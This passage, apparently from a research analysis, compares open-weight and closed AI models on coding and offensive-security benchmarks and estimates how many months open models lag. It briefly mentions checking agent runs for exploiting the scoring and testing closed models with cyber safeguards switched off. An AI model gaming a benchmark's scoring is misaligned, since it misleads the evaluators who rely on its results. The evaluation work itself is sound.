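| Devstral 2 | open | 72.2% | 48.8% | 23.4 |
| Devstral Small 2 | open | 68.0% | 38.9% | 29.1 |
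| gpt-oss-120b | open | 62.4% | 33.3% | 29.1 |

The two tests are not equally hard, so one model's drop in score is weak evidence about memorization. But GLM-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking lost no more than Opus 4.6, which suggests that memorized fixes don't explain why they scored close to closed models. Task length or type is therefore a more likely cause of the PortBench gap, although CAISI tested newer models.

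The Devstral models and gpt-oss-120b lost much more. Part of gpt-oss-120b's loss may be due to its reasoning setting. High reasoning effort nearly doubled its score in an earlier SWE-rebench round, and the February figure appears to be for the standard setting.

With 57 tasks, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 6.5 points. The leaderboard lists much smaller errors, such as 0.7 points for Opus 4.6, which evidently reflect only the variation between repeated runs. Small differences in rank therefore mean little. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking beat Kimi K2.5 by 6 points on the January tasks but trailed it by 1 point on the February ones.

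Each model had five attempts at every task, which shows how reliable it is.

| Model | Solved at least once | Solved all five times | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 34 | 1.3 million | $1.12 |
| GLM-5 | 40 | 30 | 2.2 million | $0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42 | 24 | 3.1 million | $0.75 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 solved more tasks at least once than Opus 4.6 but was much less consistent. It would therefore gain more from repeated attempts if a verifier could pick out the successful ones. It also used more than twice as many tokens, so a tight limit would have hurt it more. SWE-rebench used to stop every agent after 80 steps, and GLM-4.6 hit that limit about twice as often as GLM-4.5. The maintainers removed the limit for the February round because it had become "a hindrance, not a protection".

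### One terminal scaffold for SWE-bench Pro

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, tracks models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS ran every model in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a terminal. It then checked this setup against OpenAI's Codex and the developers' published scores.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Published score |
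|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not tested | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not tested | 51.6% |

A shared scaffold does not suit all models equally. Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6 points in Terminus-2 but trails it by 4 points in the published scores. CAIS found that GPT-5 lost as much as 25 points in the plain terminal, while the two Claude models lost almost nothing or did better.

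These are all closed models, but open ones can have the same problem, as the gpt-oss models did when a scaffold lacked the tools they expected. But an unsuitable scaffold doesn't always put the open model at a disadvantage. OpenAI's models did worse in a plain loop than in Codex, so ReAct may have held back both GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro on PortBench.

### Seventy security tasks and a simulated network

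AISI measured both short and long security work in its July 2026 study of open-weight models. The short tests are 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty:

- 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience.
- 25 suit apprentices with one to three years of experience.
- 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years.
- 8 suit experts with more than ten years.

Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI reports the average success rate. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The result for GLM-5.2 held at all four difficulty levels, but the comparison at the expert level is weak because it includes only eight tasks.

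CAISI, using different tasks, also rated GLM-5.2's overall cyber capability as close to that of Opus 4.6. On 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%. CAISI had earlier measured 46% for Opus 4.6 and estimated 32% for V4 Pro from a subset of the tasks.

AISI's longer test was "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated company network, with ten runs per model and up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading closed models on security when Anthropic released it seven months before V4 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol got furthest, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder.

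Both open models trailed further on the network range than on the short tasks. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks, though it reports broadly similar results on its other ranges.

A full range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An Opus run therefore cost about 71 times as much as a V4 Pro run, compared with a roughly 45-fold difference between Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro on short tasks. These are estimates based on the developers' list prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers.

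How cheap an open model looks also depends on the closed model it is compared with. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar overall capability, on tasks that both solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, but its cost ranged only from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Switching from Opus to a small closed model would bring most of the same large saving, provided that model could do the task.

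### Kimi K3 and the hardest steps

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot released the model's weights. The table shows results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The average ExploitBench score for the leading closed models comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

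| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs out of 10 | not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with a full exploit, out of 41 | not reported | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was a clear advance on GLM-5.2. A model that averages step 17 has done less than half of the work, because the later steps, according to TechInformed, need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The model finished the range in one of ten runs, but ten runs are too few to show how often it would succeed. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends from under 1% to about 45%.

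ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known weakness in a browser component into a working exploit. It has 41 tasks, and a model earns credit for up to 16 milestones on each, from reproducing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 did not reach the last milestone on any task. If it had a 10% chance of doing so on each task, it would fail on all 41 only about 1% of the time, so its true success rate is probably below 10%.

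The scoring rule strongly affects how large this gap looks. Kimi K3 scored more than 40% of the leading models' average when partial credit was given, but zero when only full exploits counted. Partial credit is better for tracking progress toward a capability, while the count of full exploits is closer to what an attacker could achieve with the model alone.

The leading closed models in this comparison are not named. In CAISI's report from two weeks earlier, the highest ExploitBench score was 57.2%, for Claude Mythos Preview, so the 76% average probably includes newer models or reflects different test settings. GLM-5.2's score also rose, from 21.4% in the first report to 24% in the second.

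The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's training may explain why it scores well on general tests but poorly on cyber tests. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training the model on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. If those outputs covered mostly general knowledge and programming, the model would have learned little about security from them. The test results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

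### Bounded tasks, scenarios and open-ended research

Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models on security work, uses three test suites of increasing length. Atomic Tasks are limited technical exercises, CyScenarioBench consists of attacks with several stages that depend on each other, and FrontierCyber tests whether the model can find vulnerabilities in real targets.

In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 did well on some of the limited tasks but solved nothing in the other two suites. It often completed the first stage of a scenario and then failed to build on it. Irregular judged its technical depth similar to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but all three closed models did better on complete scenarios.

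Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to record a verified solution on CyScenarioBench, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. No publicly tested model had solved any of the benchmark's tasks by the end of 2025, and closed models first did so in early 2026. However, Kimi K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber. Irregular attributes the model's remaining deficit more to poor reliability over long tasks than to missing security knowledge.

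If that diagnosis is right, a scaffold with better memory and planning might recover some of the missing performance. Similar additions helped GPT-5.2 in Deng and colleagues' tests, but GPT-5.2 was already strong enough to use them. Neither AISI nor Irregular reports testing Kimi K3 in such a scaffold.

### The closed and open frontiers in December 2026

"The Last Ones" has become too easy for the best closed models, so AISI has built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one whose network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps over five months, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

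| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra is the strongest closed model on AISI's published range tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done best on "The Last Ones" in July, failed every attempt. The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

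The result does not mean that a member of the public could do the same to a real company. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the older Astra model found serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

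Open-weight models have also advanced well beyond Kimi K3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that Moonshot's newer model matched Mythos 5 on three ranges with stronger security measures than "The Last Ones". Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, presumably Zero Energy. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July, while the models that anyone can download have become more capable.

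Moonshot also said it cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A version trained on that data might have scored higher.

### How CAISI turns scores into a lag

A table of scores does not directly show how many months one model is behind another. CAISI calculates this with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as a question:

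*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that model *i* solves task *j*, θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 12% when it is two units lower.

CAISI estimates both the abilities (θ) and the difficulties (δ) by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. Within one benchmark, a solved task counts the same whether it is easy or hard. The difficulties matter when models were given different tests. The method can still compare those models if there is enough overlap to place the tasks on one scale. The overall calculation for V4 Pro used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and weighted five subject areas equally.

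CAISI then converts θ to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI gives GPT-5.5 a rating of 1,260 and V4 Pro a rating of 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds on any given task:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

If V4 Pro has a 50% chance on a task, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has about 61%.

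CAISI estimates the lag by plotting these ratings against release dates and finding when US models reached the open model's level. It also fits straight trend lines through the frontier models, those that beat every earlier model from the same country. V4 Pro performed on par with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of about six months, and to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of about four months.

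A lag in months depends on the pace of progress as well as the size of the gap. Suppose an open model is 400 points behind, which means the closed model has ten times its odds. The lag is eight months if the closed frontier rises by 50 points a month, but only four if it rises by 100.

The formula also gives each model a single ability score, which hides how much its performance varies by type of task. V4 Pro scored 74% on FrontierScience, a test of scientific reasoning, compared with 72% for Opus 4.6, and it narrowly beat Opus on all three mathematics tests. It was 14 to 16 points behind on PortBench and the capture-the-flag tasks. V4 Pro's estimated lag would probably be longer if CAISI gave more weight to agent tasks, which is a reason to prefer the separate cyber scale for questions about security. Kimi K3's position on that scale is much less certain than the other models' because it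 depends on ExploitBench alone.

Other groups calculate the lag differently. For example, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber tests.

### Benchmark choice, scaffolds and token limits

On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looks about as capable as closed models released two months earlier, rather than eight. CAISI also chose its tests, but it says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not select tests by their results. That commitment doesn't make the suite representative of what people do with coding agents.

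Because PortBench is private, outsiders can't check it for faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. But the V4 Pro preview also trailed Opus 4.8 by 45 points on the DeepSWE benchmark, so the large gap is not unique to CAISI's test.

Another concern is that CAISI, which uses a generic scaffold, tends to report lower scores on SWE-bench Verified than other evaluators do. CAISI attributes the gap to differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. Its scores for V4 Pro and its earlier scores for Kimi K2 Thinking help show which models' results fall furthest below those of other evaluators. The first row assumes that CAISI tested the larger gpt-oss model.

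| Model | Weights | Developer's score | CAISI's score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 62.4% | 42.6% | 19.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open | 71.3% | 56.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 74.9% | 63.0% | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 80.6% | 73.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 80.8% | 79% | 1.8 |

The open models lost 3 to 8 points more than the closed model of their period. Either CAISI's setup suits them less well, or their developers scored them more generously. If the setup is the whole cause, it would explain most of V4 Pro's 5-point deficit to Opus 4.6 on this test. An effect of that size would explain a much smaller share of V4 Pro's 34-point deficit to GPT-5.5 on PortBench, although the effect could be larger on longer tasks.

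CAISI checked its installation of each model by reproducing the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For GLM-5.2, it also reproduced a mathematics score. These checks make faulty weights or settings unlikely, but they don't test the agent loop, because answering the questions requires no tool calls. The prompt can matter even without tools, since GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower until CAISI used a response format supplied by Z.ai.

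Models can rank differently from one task to another under the same setup. Kimi K2 Thinking did much better than gpt-oss on SWE-bench Verified but trailed it on the Cybench security tasks, by 40.0% to 49.5%. On CVE-Bench, another security test, Kimi led again, by 50.5% to 42.2%. If the agent loop simply suited one model better, that model would probably have led on all three.

Token limits are a particular concern on long tasks, because a model that takes many steps or writes long reasoning may reach the limit while it is still making progress. AISI's limit of 100 million tokens must include repeated text, because V4 Pro could not otherwise have completed a full run for $1.19. At the April prices CAISI lists, DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input and 1.45 cents per million of repeated input. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the scaffold never shortens the history, an agent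 reaches 100 million tokens after about 450 turns.

AISI checked whether the token limit affected its short-task results by raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and running its full suite of 96 tasks. Each open model still matched the same closed models. AISI does not report a similar check for the range, so the limit there may have held back Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. More tokens could also help the closed models, and only runs with a higher limit would show which group gains more.

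AISI says its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, because it did not search for the prompts and settings that suit them best. It gives no measurement to support "slightly". Wei and colleagues' low-budget improvements to a Qwen security agent had a large effect, though on an older model and easier tasks.

Safeguards affect the comparison in the opposite direction. CAISI and AISI asked for versions of the leading closed models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the closed models' scores reflect their underlying capability. V4 Pro refused only a few of AISI's tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the agencies' security tasks. Ordinary customers of a closed service may get much less help with such work than these scores suggest, so the gap between the help the public can get from open and closed models is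 probably smaller than the measured gap.

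## Estimates of how many months open models lag

Published estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about two to ten months. The shortest come from general indexes that measure the lag on the day an open model's weights are released, and the longest come from tests with private questions. Most estimates for software and security agents fall between four and eight months. These figures depend heavily on the agent's setup. In one study, a larger token budget improved a closed model's performance by the equivalent of about ten months of progress.

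### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates an agent by the length of task it can complete, measured in human working time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or security to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable time. The professionals have about five years' experience on average but have never seen the task's code. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

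METR next chooses a scaffold for the model on a small development set of tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, checks for runs that exploited the scoring, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

*p*(*t*) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a human *t* minutes, and σ is the same S-shaped function that CAISI uses. The fit supplies *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. CAISI infers a task's difficulty from the models' own results, whereas METR sets it in advance from the time a human takes.

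For DeepSeek-R1-0528, the May 2025 version of R1, the curve crosses 50% at 31 minutes and 80% at just under 4 minutes. Those points imply a β of about 0.45, which gives the model a 29% chance of succeeding at a two-hour task and a 14% chance at an eight-hour one.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster. An agent succeeds about half the time overall on tasks as long as its horizon, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

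That pattern limits the argument in *louismegatron's Shortform* that Chinese open models can match leading US ones on METR's tasks at a lower cost by running twice. A second run doesn't help on tasks that the model always fails.

### Open-weight models on METR's tasks

In mid-2025, METR tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models in its Triframe scaffold, with eight runs on each of 131 tasks. The table below shows their horizons with METR's confidence intervals. The last two columns, calculated from METR's data, show the first closed model with a longer horizon and how many months earlier it appeared.

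| Open model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | Interval | First closed model above it | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2.2 | 0.7–4.7 | GPT-4 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5.2 | 2.2–10.8 | GPT-4 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18.5 | 8.8–34.7 | o1-preview | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 26.9 | 13.7–50.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 3.0 |
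| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23.1 | 11.0–41.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31.2 | 13.0–63.9 | o1 | 5.7 |

Open models improved a lot between the Qwen models and DeepSeek-V3, and the lag fell from more than a year to about three months. After January 2025, open models' horizons barely grew while closed models kept improving. GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes is almost the same as Qwen2.5-72B's, so the 18-month lag estimate would shrink sharply if Qwen's horizon were slightly longer.

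METR spent about one workday per model on elicitation, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and it acknowledges that another scaffold might improve performance a lot. OpenAI's o3, the best closed model in METR's data when R1-0528 appeared, had a horizon of 92 minutes. To match it, R1-0528 would have needed a scaffold that tripled its horizon. METR's later comparison of scaffolds suggests that changing the scaffold alone is unlikely to do that, but the comparison included only closed models, and gpt-oss-120b did very badly in a scaffold without its usual tools.

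R1-0528 had 8 million tokens per run, and METR's preliminary analysis suggested that more would not help it much. Only Qwen2.5-72B might have benefited from a larger budget, but the service running it was too unreliable for longer runs.

METR added gpt-oss-120b to its series in August 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking in November. In a comment under *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 LessWrong analysis, a reader puts Kimi K2 Thinking's time horizon at 58 minutes, without a confidence interval. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier, has a time horizon of 54 minutes. The first closed models above 58 minutes, o3 and o4-mini, came out 6.7 months before Kimi K2 Thinking. If the comment is right, the lag on METR's tasks was a little longer in November than in May.

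Every model that METR added between December 2025 and May 2026 was closed. Testing an open model takes extra preparation because METR has to find a provider that runs it correctly and keeps no record of the private tasks.

A current comparison would also need harder tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR still considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

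### One lag worked out in two ways

R1-0528's estimated lag depends heavily on how "catching up" is defined. Its 31-minute horizon is closest to the 29 minutes of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet version released on 22 October 2024. R1-0528 was released on 28 May 2025, so by this measure it lags by 218 days, or 7.2 months.

The other method counts from the first closed model that did better than R1-0528. This was o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes and a release date of 5 December 2024 in METR's data, so the lag is 174 days, or 5.7 months. Both calculations are reasonable. They differ because R1-0528's horizon falls between those of o1 and an older closed model, and the first method counts from the older model.

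The uncertainty in the horizon affects the lag far more than this difference of a month and a half. If R1-0528's true horizon were 13 minutes, the bottom of its interval, the first closed model above it would be the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the lag would be 11 months. If it were 64 minutes, the first closed models above it would be o3 and o4-mini, which came out only six weeks before R1-0528.

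The interval may overstate the uncertainty about which model is better. All the models attempted largely the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would lengthen all their horizons. Comparing the models task by task would probably give a narrower range of lags, but it would not remove the effect of the agent setup. METR lists the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a different agent from the one that ran the DeepSeek models.

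The estimated lag also depends on the required reliability. At an 80% success rate, R1-0528's horizon was 3.8 minutes, shorter than the original R1's 4.3 minutes. The first closed model with a longer horizon than R1-0528 was o1-preview, released 8.5 months earlier. A user who needs an agent to succeed most of the time might therefore have seen a longer lag than the 50% figure suggests, although the 80% estimates are also very uncertain.

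### Time horizons for security work

Lyptus Research measured models' time horizons on 291 offensive security tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, horizons grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. The doubling time was 9.8 months over the whole period and 5.7 months for models released since 2024.

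*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* identifies GLM-5 as the best open-weight model. GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed trend, in which the time horizon also doubles every 5.7 months. If both figures are right, GLM-5's horizon was about half as long as that of the closed trend, or roughly an hour and a half.

GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task to 10.5 hours with 10 million, or about 1.8 doublings. At 5.7 months per doubling, the gain from the larger budget is equivalent to ten months of progress, which is more than GLM-5's lag.

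Some of that increase may come from a second attempt rather than the extra tokens, because *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes the larger budget as a rerun of the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. The lag would stay the same only if GLM-5's horizon also rose by a factor of 3.4 under the same conditions. The true lag would be longer if GLM-5 stopped making progress sooner than GPT-5.3 Codex, and shorter if the original token limit had cut GLM-5 off more often.

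Cyber horizons from separate studies are not comparable. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) describes a June 2025 study that used five benchmarks and found a horizon of 6 minutes for the best models, doubling about every five months. At that pace, reaching GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon of 3.1 hours would take almost five doublings, or about two years, but the model appeared only eight months later. Much of the difference must come from the methods. Peters lists single-shot evaluation as a limitation of the June study, so its models probably had much less opportunity to correct their mistakes.

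### Lags on composite indexes

Few groups run enough agent tests to track every release, so many estimates use an index that combines results from other tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), like CAISI's ratings, combines them on a single scale. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI put open models' average lag at three months in its headline and 3.5 months in its detailed method, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 ECI points.

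The lag varied a lot within that period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed models for a time in 2024.

For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points on its index. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model did not score significantly higher. It resamples the benchmark results many times, refits the index each time, and counts an open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples.

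This rule is lenient because an open model can count as caught up while its best estimate is still lower, and a model with less data passes more easily. If Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months. The 8-point gap suggests a similar lag. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points equal almost seven months of progress.

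Indexes based on general tests may not reflect security skill. Barry found that GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026, scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, so the lag is not limited to cyber work.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate, based on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach Kimi's score. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

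| Open model | Lag when the weights appeared (days) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Raschka's release-day figures leave out the waiting time between open releases. If a new open leader appears every three months and is always two months behind on its first day, the lag grows from two months to five before the next release and averages 3.5 months. Epoch AI's day-by-day average includes this waiting time, so it should normally be longer than a release-day figure for the same models. Amazon Ergo's 175 days also show that a new open model can be much further behind than the best open model already available.

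### Private tests and public ones

*How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight that are at least partly private. Open models lagged by four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. The people who run WeirdML, one of the private tests, did the analysis, mainly using data that Epoch AI collected.

The estimate uses a series of score thresholds for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. The lag is the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, so the lag for each threshold is about 4.3 months. The method produced about 110 measurements.

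Many models have no scores on many of the tests, so the first model recorded as crossing a threshold may not be the first that could have crossed it. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each recorded model was plausibly the first, and the researchers overruled it in some cases, always to accept a measurement it had rejected.

The most obvious explanation for the longer lag on private questions is that open developers benefit more from public ones. They may fail to remove public questions from their training data, or tune their models to raise scores on well-known tests. The researchers suspect both and think the lag on real work is probably longer still, though they call this speculation. SWE-rebench's results on new GitHub issues suggest that memorized answers cannot be the whole explanation, but tuning for a type of task could still help open models on new examples of it.

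The private benchmarks also differ from the public ones in subject. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, and reasoning had the longest lag of any category. There are too few benchmarks to separate the effect of being private from the effect of subject.

Some features of the private tests may make the lag look longer than it is. Several testers protect their questions by running open models through outside providers that promise not to keep the data, and faulty installations can lower a model's score slightly. OpenAI had access to part of the mathematics test FrontierMath, and some closed models may have been exposed to questions from the ARC-AGI puzzle tests. Either kind of exposure could make a closed model cross a threshold earlier than it should. These problems cast doubt on the exact figure of eight to ten months, but their effects would have to be large to explain the whole difference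 of about four months.

### Why the estimates disagree

The table collects the main results. Where it lists two values, they come from two rules applied to the same data.

| Measure | Open model or period | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Software time horizon | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 5.7 or 7.2 |
| Cyber time horizon | GLM-5 | 5.7 |
| ECI | average, January–May 2026 | 4 or 6 |
| Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
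| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 |
| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 |
| Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 or 3.1 |

Some of the spread comes from how the lag is defined. The choice of definition changed the result by one to two months for R1-0528, the ECI and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The threshold method can produce longer lags than a comparison with the nearest closed model, because it counts every gap that a new open model closes, including old ones. When a reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on one measurement, the researchers explained that it had closed a ten-month-old gap, although the model itself was not that far behind the frontier.

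The choice of tasks probably matters more. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while CAISI puts the model's overall lag at about six months and AISI's results range from four months on short security tasks to almost seven on a simulated network. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by 64 days on the Progress Index, but AISI found it comparable on cyber ranges to Claude Mythos 5, which is about five months older than Kimi's open weights. The general indexes include short questions, whereas an agent on a cyber range has to complete many steps that depend on earlier ones.

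Agent setup is harder to account for because most of these studies use only one setup per model. A composite index may combine an open model's score in a plain loop with a closed model's score in its developer's own agent. The GPT-5.3 Codex result suggests that differences in token budget alone could outweigh the lag on long security tasks. Adjusting the final scores cannot correct for this, so each model would have to be rerun with a larger token budget and a suitable scaffold.

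Missing tests can make the estimated lag too long or too short. If the first open model to reach a level isn't tested, the lag is measured to a later model and looks too long. Epoch AI noted this problem in October 2025, when it had too few results to rate gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2. The lag looks too short when outsiders can't test a company's best closed model. All the estimates here compare publicly available models, so they leave out the stronger ones that closed developers keep for internal use.

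The studies also differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was shortest around January 2025 and then grew, as it did on METR's tasks, and Epoch AI's average rose slightly from three months to four. On security tasks, AISI found that the lag shrank from 6–10 months in its earlier internal tests to 4–7 months in July 2026. Both trends could be real if open developers caught up in general skills first and began serious agent training later. Z.ai's report that cyber skill improved unexpectedly fast during post-training is consistent with that explanation, but the studies' methods differ so much that the opposite trends may not be real.

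### A constant lag with a growing gap

A lag in months measures how much earlier a closed model first reached an open model's score, not how much more closed models can do now. On the Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, level with GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60 by June, but GLM-5.2's lag would still have been 3.4 months if Fable 5 had scored 70.

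The gap can also widen steadily while the lag stays the same. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, METR's revised estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, down from 165 with the old tasks. If closed models keep to that pace and open ones follow exactly six months behind, the closed model's horizon is always about 2.6 times as long:

2^(183/131) ≈ 2.6

| Closed model's horizon | Open model's horizon | Gap |
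|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 4 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 16 hours | 6.1 hours | 9.9 hours |

Moving from the first row to the last takes about 17 months. The lag and the ratio never change, but the gap grows sixteenfold.

A company choosing between an open and a closed agent needs to know the present performance gap on its own work, because even when the lag is small, the closed agent may finish a job that the open one can't. The lag in months is more useful to someone preparing for misuse, because it indicates how soon a dangerous skill may reach open models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

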